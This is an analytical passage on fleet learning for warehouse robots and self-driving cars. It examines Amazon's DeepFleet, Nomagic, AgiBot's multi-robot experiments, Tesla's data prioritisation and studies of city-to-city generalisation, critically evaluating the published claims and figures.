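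Both reports describe a licence to models. Such a licence doesn't need to include the customers' recordings, but the models retain some of what they learned from those recordings. Amazon could therefore benefit from picks made in other retailers' warehouses, including those of its competitors, without receiving any recordings. If one of those retailers later had its recordings deleted from Covariant's store, the models Amazon had already received would not change.

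The deal may also have affected what data Covariant could collect afterwards. According to Fabbri's *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon's AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws*, a whistleblower complaint valued the deal at $380 million and alleged that its terms restrict Covariant's ability to sell its technology to other companies. Amazon says the deal is legal. If the allegation is correct, Covariant would gain fewer new sites, and its future data would reflect the goods and buildings of its existing customers.

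### DeepFleet and the movement of whole floors

Amazon's mobile robots carry shelves of goods to workers or take packages to chutes. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes models that predict how hundreds of these robots will move around a floor. The models learned from recordings of hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon warehouses around the world. The recordings contain each robot's position, heading, goal, load and actions, and a map of the floor.

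These models can be trained without anyone labeling success. In the robot-centric design, the model takes in a robot's recent history and surroundings and assigns a probability to each possible next action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting. Training raises the probability of the action the robot took. This is imitation learning, so if Amazon's existing traffic software sends robots on a needlessly long route, the model learns to predict that route. Accurate predictions can help engineers foresee traffic jams, but finding a better route requires a further step.

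The researchers compared four designs in a test covering seven days on seven warehouse floors. They gave each model a real situation, had it predict the next 60 seconds by feeding its own predictions back in, and compared the result with what the robots did.

| Design | What the model sees | Parameters | Robot-hours of training data | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot and its surroundings | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
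| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of linked locations | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot and the whole floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as an image, one pixel per location | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths, after a program has aligned their timing as well as it can. The congestion error concerns the share of travel time that robots lose to each other:

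$$\text{delay} = \frac{t_{\text{total}} - t_{\text{free}}}{t_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{total}}$ is the real travel time and $t_{\text{free}}$ is what it would have been if robots could pass through one another. If a set of trips takes 100 minutes but would take 80 without interference, the delay is 20%. A prediction with an error of 3.4% would be off by less than one percentage point, while one with an error of 186.6% could put the delay at 57%.

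The robot-centric model did best on most measures, but the robot-floor model predicted the timing of loading and unloading more accurately. The researchers caution against comparing the models directly because their size and training data differ so much. It is also unclear whether the training data included other days from the seven test floors. If it did, the models were tested on familiar warehouses and could do worse in a new one. Seven days also can't cover a year's seasonal peaks, and the researchers don't break down the published errors by floor.

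Amazon has claimed that DeepFleet improves travel efficiency by 10%, but the DeepFleet paper doesn't include that figure or report a live trial. It describes congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications still in development. The tests measured how closely the models predict robots' movements, and accurate predictions don't by themselves shorten trips. To support the 10% figure, Amazon would need to publish travel times with and without DeepFleet on comparable warehouse floors.

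The researchers don't say how often the model is retrained or whether the manager of one warehouse could keep an older version. Amazon runs these warehouses itself, so the question of an outside customer withholding data doesn't arise in the same way.

### Nomagic's model for difficult picks

At Nomagic, specialised software handles routine picks quickly, and the vision-language-action (VLA) model takes over only in unusual situations, as Grządkowski explains in *The Dataset Advantage*. He says the robots record object geometry, motion paths, outcomes and types of failure. Nomagic (2026) announced in May 2026 that the VLA was working in live operations at the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron.

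Nomagic collects difficult cases from all its customers in a dataset it calls the Library of Chaos. It sends production data to a central system and returns retrained models to the robots over the air, according to its *Solving edge cases is solving robotics*. People review some of the data, and the company continuously runs A/B tests to compare different versions working at the same time. Jivurski said that engineers also test releases in simulation and on enough real picks in their Warsaw laboratory to get a statistically meaningful result. Nomagic doesn't say how often it retrains, or exactly which sensor readings or scans make a pick count as a success.

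Remote operators provide another kind of label. When the robot can't solve a problem, a person has historically stepped in within about 15 seconds on average, Jivurski said. Each intervention identifies a pick that the robot couldn't handle, and the operator's solution could show a later model what to do. Interventions label only the failures that the robot notices.

Nomagic told Kahn that the VLA had roughly halved the interventions that robots cause in live operations. How much this matters depends on the starting rate, which the company hasn't given. Markus Wulfmeier, its chief scientist, said that automation often stops making economic sense if a robot needs help even once an hour. At an assumed 500 picks an hour, one failure an hour is a success rate of 99.8%. Halving the failures would raise that to 99.9%, the level Nomagic says customers demand, but a robot that started with 100 failures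 an hour would still have 50.

Fewer calls for help also don't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because a robot might put the wrong item in a box without calling for help. Nomagic says its VLA doesn't reach 99.9% by itself, so its older software catches errors and enforces safety. Nomagic's *Library of Chaos* cites picking coverage above 95%, but doesn't define coverage or give a rate of wrong or damaged items. The Next Web's *Nomagic's warehouse robots got an AI brain* notes that the claims are the company's own.

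### Do more deployments make a better model?

Nomagic claims that every new difficult case makes every robot in its fleet more capable. The intervention rate halved when Nomagic added a VLA to the older software, but the gain could come from the VLA's design, the models it builds on, or data from Brack's own warehouse. To test the claim directly, Nomagic could train one model on Brack's picks and another on all customers' picks, then compare them at Brack. It already runs A/B tests, so it could probably do this, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

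In *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*, Wulfmeier is more cautious than his company's marketing. He expects deployment data to provide the final gains in reliability, but he lists as open questions what transfers best between sites and robot types, and how well success predictors (models that judge whether an attempt worked) can help robots find and fix their own failures. He also writes that engineers can cheaply improve a model with imperfect recordings from the older software, although plain imitation would copy the imperfections.

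Lerrel Pinto, a New York University researcher with no ties to Covariant, broadly supported the case for more data in MIT Technology Review. He expected the good models to come from groups that have a lot of robot data or can generate it. DeepFleet's measurements offer some support. Its larger models reached a lower training error with the same amount of data, and more data lowered the error further. For the graph-floor design, the researchers estimated that a model with about a billion parameters would need 6.6 million recorded floor episodes to make the best use of its computing budget.

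The same paper shows that more data doesn't guarantee a better model. The image-floor model's position error was more than twice that of the graph-floor model, even though it had 50% more training data and almost 70 times as many parameters. The researchers suspect that treating each robot as a pixel makes interactions between robots hard to learn. Hardware can also limit performance. Nomagic had to build a special gripper for open shoeboxes because ordinary suction grippers couldn't handle them reliably. Addverb's engineer said that when a good deployment goes wrong, the cause is often a changed workflow or a mechanical breakdown rather than the model.

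### A bad update to an arm and to a traffic system

If an update makes a picking arm worse at gripping plastic bags, each failure mostly affects only that arm at first. It drops a bag or calls for help, and the arm beside it can keep working. The failure also shows up quickly in the pick results. But every arm with the same update may have the same trouble, and the arms rely on the same people to rescue them.

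If 200 arms each call an operator once every two hours, and each call takes a minute, the resulting 100 calls an hour are enough work for fewer than two operators. If a bad update raises the rate to ten calls per arm per hour, there are 2,000 calls an hour, enough work for more than 33 operators. The operators couldn't maintain a 15-second response time measured in normal conditions. Nomagic's harness could limit the damage by returning routine work to the older software, provided the update hadn't changed that software too.

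A traffic system can cause trouble without any robot making an obvious mistake. Suppose a crossing can handle $\mu = 60$ robots a minute and $\lambda = 48$ arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and crossing times, each robot spends on average

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

minutes waiting and crossing, which here is 5 seconds. If an update sends 57 robots a minute through the crossing because the route looks shorter, the average rises to 20 seconds. Traffic has grown by 19% and the delay has quadrupled. On a real floor, the queue could then block other routes and delay robots that never use the crossing.

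A jam is more likely than a collision, at least if the live system works like the one in DeepFleet's simulations. There, a robot must reserve locations before moving through them, and it waits if another robot has already reserved one. Every robot may still complete its trip, so engineers couldn't detect the problem from a simple success label. They would have to compare travel times or throughput for the whole floor. If they later trained the model on recordings from the congested floor, it would learn to predict the congestion as normal traffic.

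### Keeping data out or keeping an old model

Nomagic advertises over-the-air upgrades but doesn't say whether a customer can refuse them, leave an A/B test or keep data from its picks out of training. These choices are separate, so a retailer that withholds its data may protect information about its products and packaging but still receives a model trained on data about other retailers' goods. It also gives up its influence over that model.

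Freezing the model protects a site from a bad update but not from changes in its own stock. A retailer that froze its model in July could find in December that its robots struggle with winter coats. The retailer would need both the right to refuse updates and the right to return to the old version after trying a new one.

*Production Flywheels* (2026), an online book chapter that addresses the same problem in factories, argues that manufacturers should settle in their contracts who controls robots' failure and recovery logs and who may retrain on them. The Covariant licence suggests that these contracts should also settle who controls the trained model, because a supplier can pass on the model without passing on any of the logs.

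## AgiBot's experiments with up to 96 robots training one model

The Chinese robot maker AgiBot and its research partners have come closer than Nomagic to testing whether pooled data make a better model. In 2026 they described two fleet learning loops in detail. They repeated the training in the second loop with fleets of different sizes. Larger fleets usually produced a better shared model, but training with some small fleets made it worse.

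### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

In the first project, Learning While Deploying, Wang and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks. Four were grocery tasks, such as moving a misplaced item to the right shelf. The other four were brewing tea, juicing fruit, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, and each takes three to five minutes. Four of the 16 robots worked on the grocery tasks and three on each of the longer tasks, so all the new recordings of tea-making came from three robots.

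The reinforcement learning had two stages. The first used 652.5 hours of stored recordings. About half were human demonstrations, and the rest were earlier robot attempts and sessions in which operators deliberately explored ways a task could fail. In the second stage, the fleet worked for four hours and added about 60 robot-hours of data. The robots uploaded both successes and failures, and people took over when they judged that a robot needed correcting. All of this data went into one pool.

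During the second stage, the training program drew about equally from the old and new recordings. By the end, an hour of new data therefore carried about 11 times the weight of an hour of old data. If the program used the same ratio from the start, that figure was more than 40 times after the first hour, when the fleet had collected only about 15 robot-hours. A fault in those early recordings could have had a large effect on the model.

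Wang and colleagues built on an earlier AgiBot system, described in *SOP* (2026). That system gives every task the same weight. Within a task, it raises the share of new data, up to 80%, when the model's recent error on that data is high. This helps the model adapt to situations it handles badly. It could also give more weight to wrong recordings, since the model will often predict those badly too.

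In an eight-hour test with 16 robots, a finished episode typically took 41 seconds to reach the training program, and a new model took 38 seconds to reach the robots. In the main experiments, the program sent out a new version every 50 training steps. The published algorithm has no equivalent of the "Accept" step in the Shanghai monograph's equations, so the robots load each version without a comparison against the last one. People were there to take over if a version behaved badly, but a company with robots at hundreds of sites couldn't count on that.

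### A critic for mixed outcomes

In a fleet's data, the same situation can lead to success in one recording and failure in another. A critic that learns only the average can miss a good method that robots rarely used. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model, $V$, to predict the whole spread of values that the critic gives to the recorded actions in a situation. The critic's training target then uses a high quantile of that spread:

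$$y = r + \gamma^H\,\text{Quantile}_\tau\big(V(s')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward during a short sequence of $H$ actions, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. Suppose eight of ten recorded actions in $s'$ have a value of 0.1 and the other two have 0.9. The average is 0.26, but the quantile at $\tau = 0.9$ is 0.9. The critic learns that $s'$ is a good situation to reach, because the recordings contain a way to succeed from there. When the predictions in $V$ are very uncertain, the program lowers $\tau$ by up to 0.3, which makes the target less optimistic.

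On the long tasks, the final model scored 0.91 with this method and 0.78 with a conventional single-number estimate. But the method's optimism depends on correct labels, because a few failures marked as successes could also look like a rare good way to do the task.

### What the fleet's four hours added

Wang and colleagues compared their model with one trained only on demonstrations and one trained with HG-DAgger, a form of imitation learning in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it needs help. The HG-DAgger model also had about 60 robot-hours of new data.

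| Average score | Demonstrations only | HG-DAgger | First stage (stored recordings) | Second stage (fleet data added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four grocery tasks | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Four long tasks | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| All eight | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The overall score rose by 0.19, but 0.12 of that came from the first stage, before the fleet had collected anything new. The fleet's own data mattered most on the long tasks, where it provided about half the gain. No task scored lower after the second stage than after the first, which is some evidence that one model can keep improving on several jobs without getting worse at others. HG-DAgger scored 0.60 on tea-making, slightly below the 0.64 of the model it started from. The researchers suspect this was because people's corrections were inconsistent.

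The 0.95 includes partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks completed. On the long tasks, evaluators gave each step 1 point for success, 0.5 for success with a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for failure, then averaged the steps. A robot that completes six of seven steps perfectly and fails the last gets 0.86, even though it didn't finish the task. The paper doesn't give the number of test attempts behind each score, so it is hard to tell whether a difference as small as the one in tea-making is real. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety.

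### Learning from other robots' successes

Learning While Deploying still needed people to take over from robots. A company can buy another hundred robots more easily than it can find skilled operators to correct them. The second project, Collective Experience Learning, therefore uses no human corrections in the last stage of training. AgiBot released it in October 2026 with Tsinghua University and the company Infinigence AI.

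*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports results on five tabletop tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, charging a phone, fastening screws in a stool and packing a phone into its box. The researchers trained a separate model for each task, each starting from π0. They tested each version 120 times, 60 on each of two robots that had contributed no training data.

Training on human demonstrations gave a mean success rate of 36.3%. HG-DAgger, using corrections from the operators of several robots, raised it to 81.0%. The new method raised it to 97.3% with the largest fleet used for each task. People provided the actions used to reach 81.0%, although the headline of 紫牛新闻's *机器人不用人教了，96台“教学相长”把活干成？* (2026) says robots no longer need people to teach them.

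In the last stage, the robots work without human corrections, and an operator labels every episode as a success or a failure. The successes go into a shared store for the model to imitate, while the failures only affect how often it trains on each success. The store keeps only the latest 350,000 frames for each training process, or about 100 phone-packing episodes. A bad recording therefore eventually drops out of the training data, unlike in the Shanghai monograph's version of the loop. Its effects can last longer if robots learn to copy it and record new successes in the same style.

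A label of "failure" doesn't show when the attempt went wrong, so the program takes up to three seconds of recording from near the end. It skips the last third of a second, which may show only the aftermath. It converts each frame into a list of numbers $z$ that combines features of the camera images with the robot's joint positions, and then searches every stored success for the most similar stretch. For a failure clip of $M$ frames, the distance to a stored success is

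$$c = \min_p \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left\lVert z^{\text{fail}}_i - z^{\text{success}}_{p_i}\right\rVert$$

where $p_i$ is the frame of the success that the program pairs with frame $i$ of the failure. Each $p_i$ must be one or two frames after the previous one, so the program can also match a success in which the robot took up to twice as long over the same movement.

The program picks the ten closest successes and adds a second of recording before and after each matching stretch. In one phone-packaging example, a robot keeps adjusting the lid's angle until it topples over. The search finds moments when robots held the lid in a similar position and got it onto the box, and the model trains more on those.

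To do this, the program gives every one-second sequence of actions a sampling weight $w$, which it updates after a failure:

$$w \leftarrow 0.88\,w + m$$

Here $m$ is the fraction of the sequence that lies inside a retrieved stretch. A new sequence starts with a weight of 0.5. After the next failure, its weight rises to 1.44 if all of it is retrieved and drops to 0.44 if none of it is, so a fully retrieved sequence becomes more than three times as likely to appear in training as one that was not retrieved. The weight approaches 8.3 if the whole sequence is retrieved after every failure, and falls below 0.04 after 20 failures if it is never retrieved. Training therefore favours recent recordings and moments that resemble recent failures.

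### Why copying successes should help, and when it didn't

There is a mathematical argument for imitating a robot's own successes. Let $J$ be the policy's chance of success, and let $y$ be 1 for a successful episode and 0 otherwise. The gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change to the model raises success fastest, is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[y\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(A_t\mid o_t)\Big] = J\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(A_t\mid o_t)\,\Big|\,y=1\Big]$$

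where $A_t$ is an action sequence and $o_t$ is what the robot observed. The last expectation is the direction in which imitating successful episodes moves the model. The two directions are the same, so a small enough step of imitation makes success more likely.

A second result supports the search. In a simplified task with independent stages, training on a successful action from a stage helps in proportion to the square of that stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore helps 16 times as much as one from a stage that fails 5% of the time.

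But with 16 robots on phone packaging, plain imitation of successes made the policy worse. The full method raised the policy's score from 79.2% to 86.7%, while a version without the failure search, which drew on all stored successes equally, lowered it to 64.2%. The mathematics covers only a single small update on episodes from the current policy, whereas the real program made many updates and also used episodes from older versions, so this result doesn't contradict it. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but the successes may also have contained too few of the difficult moments.

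Success was 57.5% when the researchers left out the extra second on each side of the matches, and 75.0% when they sent new models to inference five times as often. Four of the six altered versions finished below 79.2%. One badly chosen setting could degrade the whole fleet even if every robot, label and operator was working properly.

### Small fleets that made the model worse

The researchers repeated both stages with different numbers of robots. This table shows success rates, in per cent, after HG-DAgger training.

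| Task | Demonstrations only | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 35.8 | 85.8 | 90.8 | 98.3 | – |
| Clothes folding | 65.0 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 85.8 | – |
| Phone charging | 15.8 | 0.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 | – |
| Stool assembly | 63.3 | 1.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 |
| Phone packaging | 1.7 | 1.7 | 32.5 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

With corrections from just one robot, stool assembly fell from 76 successes in 120 trials to 2, and phone charging fell from 19 successes to 1. The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The operator could matter a lot. When six people packed phones by remote control as a benchmark, one succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, while two others each succeeded in 19.

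The recovery with four robots fits this explanation, but four robots also supplied more data. Testing the policy on the robot that had collected the corrections would have helped identify the cause. If it still worked there, it had probably learned traits specific to that robot; otherwise, something else had gone wrong. The paper reports tests only on the two other robots.

Adding robots didn't always help either. Phone charging did no better with eight robots than with four, and stool assembly lost all its gains when the fleet grew from 8 to 16. The researchers think people may have been unable to monitor and correct so many robots well, though they also mention changes in the data as a possible cause. They don't report how many people supervised each fleet.

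Human corrections can be hard to imitate. The researchers discarded the start of each intervention, when an operator may hesitate or move abruptly, and filtered out the examples with the highest training error. This is almost the opposite of *SOP*, which gives more weight to data the model predicts poorly. The filter can remove mistakes, but it can also remove correct responses to rare situations. The researchers acknowledge that a high error doesn't prove the operator was wrong.

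The final stage started from the best available HG-DAgger model. For the three harder tasks, this model was trained on the combined data from several HG-DAgger runs. Combining the data had raised success on phone packaging from 67.5% to 79.2%. The next table shows the results of then having fleets of different sizes learn from their own successes.

| Task | Start | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
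|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| Clothes folding | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Phone charging | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Stool assembly | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Phone packaging | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

On all five tasks, the policy did worse after training with the smallest fleet than before. For flowers and clothes, the drop was only two or three successes in 120 trials, which could easily be chance. With eight robots, stool assembly fell by eight successes and phone packaging by ten, which could also be partly chance. But training with two robots cut phone charging from 72 successes to 48, and training with four cut phone packaging from 95 to 61. The researchers suggest that small fleets hadn't recorded enough varied successes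 to match the failures, so there was little useful data for the search to find.

No fixed number of robots was enough for every task. With four robots, performance rose by 30 points on phone charging but fell by 28 on phone packaging. A company that had tested its loop only on phone charging could have badly misjudged how it would affect phone packaging.

### More robots or more data?

Each robot in a comparison worked for the same length of time, so 96 robots collected roughly six times as much experience as 16. The rise in phone packaging from 86.7% to 98.3% therefore combines the effect of more varied hardware and surroundings with the effect of more examples. The computing setup also grew, with one training process for every four robots. The researchers could have separated these effects by running 16 robots for about 41 hours, to match the roughly 660 robot-hours of the largest run.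 If the model still did worse, the variety of robots would be the likelier explanation.

One of the paper's comparisons shows that a good result doesn't always require a fleet. A method called RLT used a single robot and about 40 complete phone-packing episodes, with frequent human corrections. It reached a success rate of 85.0%, almost the same as 16 robots learning from their own successes. The 16-robot fleet's main advantage was that it didn't need human corrections. With 96 robots, the fleet also had a clearly higher success rate than RLT.

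RLT's largest drop from the starting policy was 3.3 points, on flower arranging, far from the collapse after single-robot HG-DAgger training. RLT leaves the VLA unchanged and learns only limited adjustments to its actions, which may have reduced the damage that one robot's data could do. But the two methods started from different policies, which may also explain some of the difference.

On every task, the fleet also outperformed people who operated the robots remotely, by an average of 16.7 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the robots can pack phones more reliably than people using their own hands.

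### Uneven robots at a single site

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The fleet completed 9,834 episodes, about 24 a minute while it was working. Twenty-two robots had a total of 30 faults, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of its robot time because the other robots kept working. The software rejects outdated commands after a restart, so training doesn't pair an action with the wrong observation.

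The robots contributed unequally. One completed 45 episodes and another 222. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most attempts, while robots 6 and 7 mostly failed. In this method, a robot that mostly fails supplies few actions to imitate but many searches, so it can still influence what the fleet practises.

Suppose one robot keeps dropping the phone because its gripper is worn. The search finds similar moments from robots with good grippers, and the model trains more on those. This is probably harmless if the model needs practice at the movement anyway, but if it already does the movement well, the extra training takes time away from problems it could fix. The paper doesn't measure how individual robots affected the result. The researchers could measure this by leaving out one robot's recordings and training again.

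All the training robots and both test robots were AgiBot G2s, and the training robots worked at one site on prepared tables. The results therefore show that the learning transferred to other robots of the same type, which is useful because the single-robot policies failed that test badly. They don't show how pooling data works between a bright warehouse and a dim one, or between customers with different goods. *百台机器人如何“向同伴学习”？*, an article by 孙, 张 and colleagues (2026) for the news agency Xinhua, calls the work a prototype validation. AgiBot has reported that when it moved fleets using its earlier SOP system into unfamiliar places, success and speed first fell, then recovered after a few hours of further training.

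The model might also get worse at another task as it improves at packing phones. Collective Experience Learning couldn't detect this because it used one task per run. Learning While Deploying could detect it, but only among its eight tasks.

Outside a test site, a company would also have to replace the operators who reset the scene and judged each attempt. Packing a phone counted as a success only if the robot completed ten steps in order. A barcode scanner can confirm a warehouse pick, but it can't detect whether a manual is lying flat under a closed lid. The operators in these experiments had no reason to mislabel an episode, and nobody tried to sabotage the training. A hostile participant could influence this method either by labelling bad episodes as successes, so that the model copied them, or by making its robots fail repeatedly at a chosen moment to steer what the whole fleet practised.

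## Training data concentrated in a few drivers, cities and sites

AgiBot's training robots all worked at one site. In most fleets, some drivers, cities or customers supply far more of the training data than others. This causes skew, a mismatch between where the data come from and where the machines work. Some skew is an unintended result of where a company's customers are, but Tesla workers have described a case in which the company chose whose recordings mattered most.

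### Musk's routes and the Sunset District

Tesla's annotators, who review and label clips, gave priority to recordings from Elon Musk's cars and from a group of "VIP" drivers, according to workers interviewed by Grace Kay for a July 2024 Business Insider investigation. InsideHook's *Tesla's Self-Driving Prioritizes Elon Musk's Favorite Routes* and Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* both summarise the investigation, for which Kay spoke to more than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, all but one of them anonymously. Several had worked on routes around the premises of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and around a mansion Musk used to own. The VIPs were drivers likely to post about Full Self-Driving online, and their clips sometimes went into a separate queue. One former worker said the aim seemed to be "to make Autopilot look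 different than it was".

Electrek quotes no reply from Tesla, but some of the workers defended the practice, arguing that people who make videos about FSD push it to its limits, so their clips contain useful failures. Electrek's Fred Lambert accepts this, and adds that Musk is a tester whose feedback the company would naturally act on. But he objects that Musk has told people to judge FSD by those same videos, which may show it working better than it does for ordinary owners. Lambert had already suspected that Tesla trained mostly on west coast roads, based on his and his friends' impression, rather than any measurement, that FSD worked less well in Quebec and the north-eastern United States.

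The Information's *How Tesla Used a San Francisco Neighborhood to Improve Its Driverless Technology* describes a case in the Sunset District, a large residential area. According to a former employee, Tesla's Autopilot team noticed that drivers using FSD there were frequently taking over from the software. The cars often hesitated before turning left on two-way streets, some of which have public transport lanes down the middle. Tesla sent dozens of test drivers to the area, and its engineers worked on quick software updates for the test drivers' cars.

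This is the best argument for concentrating data on purpose. The network would have learned little about these turns from another thousand miles of easy highway, and whatever it learned in the Sunset might help on similar streets elsewhere. But Tesla can only respond to weak spots it notices. If owners drive 5,000 miles a day with FSD in one neighbourhood and take over every 20 miles, Tesla receives 250 takeovers a day. If they drive 50 miles a day in a town and take over every 10 miles, it receives five. Tesla then gets 50 times as many takeovers from the neighbourhood, even though drivers in the town take over twice as often per mile.

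The workers could say what they had labelled, but not how much it changed the cars' driving. Measuring that would require comparing intervention rates on the priority routes with those on similar ordinary routes, for the same software version, and nobody has published FSD's performance by route.

### What a nearby training drive is worth

In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured something close to this with research models on NAVSIM, a standard test built from recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. A model receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds of driving. A program scores the plan from 0 to 100, with heavy penalties for hitting something or leaving the road. In the standard version of the test, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene.

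The researchers divided each city into separate areas for training and testing, and trained a second copy of each of four models on the new training set. They compared these with the copies trained on the standard set, using 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The standard set often included the same stretch of road from a different drive, but the new set never did.

| Model | Score, standard training | Score, separate areas | Gap where a standard training drive had passed | Gap elsewhere |
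|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Almost all of the advantage of standard training came from places where a training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction. Elsewhere, standard training was no better, and Latent TransFuser did worse with it, which Poh and colleagues trace to about ten drives in Singapore. Ego-MLP plans only from the car's own motion, so it can't recognise a place, and its gap hardly depended on whether a training drive had passed. Two of the other models also draw a map of their surroundings, and after standard training they had memorised the streets and correctly drew roads that no camera could see.

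If Tesla's network memorises streets in the same way, clips from Musk's commute would improve its driving on that commute and do little for anyone else. The size of the effect would probably differ at Tesla, though, because these models learned from about 85,000 scenes and Tesla has vastly more. Ordinary owners also drive past Tesla's and SpaceX's offices, so the training data would have included those roads even without a priority queue.

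*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) concludes that memorised locations are unlikely to explain how well the driving model DrivoR performs. After Pittsburgh was removed from its training data, DrivoR's score in that city rose from 39.0 to 42.7 on a harder version of NAVSIM. In the Bench2Drive simulator, removing two towns from training barely changed its score in those towns, from 61.0 to 61.2.

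Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment using only recorded scenes. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so part of that drop is unrelated to recognising streets. The two teams used different models for this experiment, and the harder test includes computer-generated views from positions the recording car never occupied, which might not match what a model has memorised. A Tesla on a familiar road uses real images, so the recorded scenes are the closer comparison, but four seconds of planning is weak evidence about a whole journey.

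In another experiment, Löwens and colleagues switched off DrivoR's cameras and gave it stored features from earlier drives at the same spot. It scored 91.1 on the original NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. In Bench2Drive, where routes are longer and other cars cut in, it scored 34.7 with memories and 61.0 with cameras. Remembering a street can therefore be enough to plan the next four seconds well, but a car filmed on a long drive through traffic must be relying on more than a memorised route.

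### Moving a model to another city

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, tested how well a model works in a country missing from its training data. They used five public datasets to train programs that find cars in lidar data, the 3D points that a laser scanner measures. In the easiest category, a detector trained on Waymo's American data scored 85.3% on Waymo's test scenes. The same detector trained on data from around Karlsruhe, Germany, scored 11.9% on those scenes.

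The German-trained detector could still find American cars, but it often got their size wrong. The test counted a car as found only if the volume shared by the predicted box and the real one was more than 70% of the volume they covered together. Suppose a pickup is 5.0 m long, 2.0 m wide and 1.8 m high, and the detector draws a box of 4.0 by 1.8 by 1.5 m inside it. The overlap is 10.8 / 18.0, or 60%, so the pickup counts as missed. The detectors had learned the usual size of cars in their training data. When the researchers replaced the predicted sizes with the true ones, the German-trained detector's score rose to 77.1%.

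Newer experiments have tested whole driving policies rather than just car detection. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it in simulated Singapore traffic, where cars keep to the left. It reached its goal in 42% of the nine-second scenarios, left the road in 36% and collided in about 4%. In most of the other failures, it ran out of time. A policy trained in Singapore and tested in Boston failed 63% of the time. In one of those scenarios, a car drifted into the oncoming lane on the left and crashed head-on.

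The change of city explains only part of this. A policy that imitated drivers in Singapore, using 3,200 scenarios, still succeeded only 55% of the time there, so moving from Boston accounts for a drop of about 13 points. Much of the remaining failure probably came from having so little data. Even the human drivers' actions succeeded only 88% of the time when converted into the coarse steps the simulator allows.

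*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares districts within the new city. The researchers trained SparseDrive, a camera-based model, only on data from Boston and compared its planned paths with recorded human drives.

| Test location | Average path error | Planned collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
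| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The path error was similar in Queenstown and One-North, but the collision rate was more than four times as high in One-North. A single figure for Singapore would not show that difference.

### More places or more recordings?

A company with robots at a few busy sites can easily collect more recordings there. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) gives reason to doubt that this helps much at new sites. The researchers used a hand-held gripper to record people pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its mat, with up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments. They trained policies on different numbers of environments and demonstrations, then tested them on a robot arm in eight places that were not in the training data.

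The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law:

$$1 - \text{score} \approx \beta M^{-a}$$

where $M$ is the number of training environments, each with its own object, and $\beta$ and $a$ are positive constants that depend on the task. They found no such rule for the number of demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 environments, performance stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total, which is 50 per environment each time. With 50 demonstrations from each of 32 environments, the policies succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts on four tasks.

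The researchers' formula for the mouse task predicts that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 environments, 37 times as many as the 32 behind their score of 0.93. Their averages also hide weak results in some environments. On water pouring, the mean success rate across the eight test environments was 85.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points. Since no environment can exceed 100%, at least one must have been at about two-thirds or lower.

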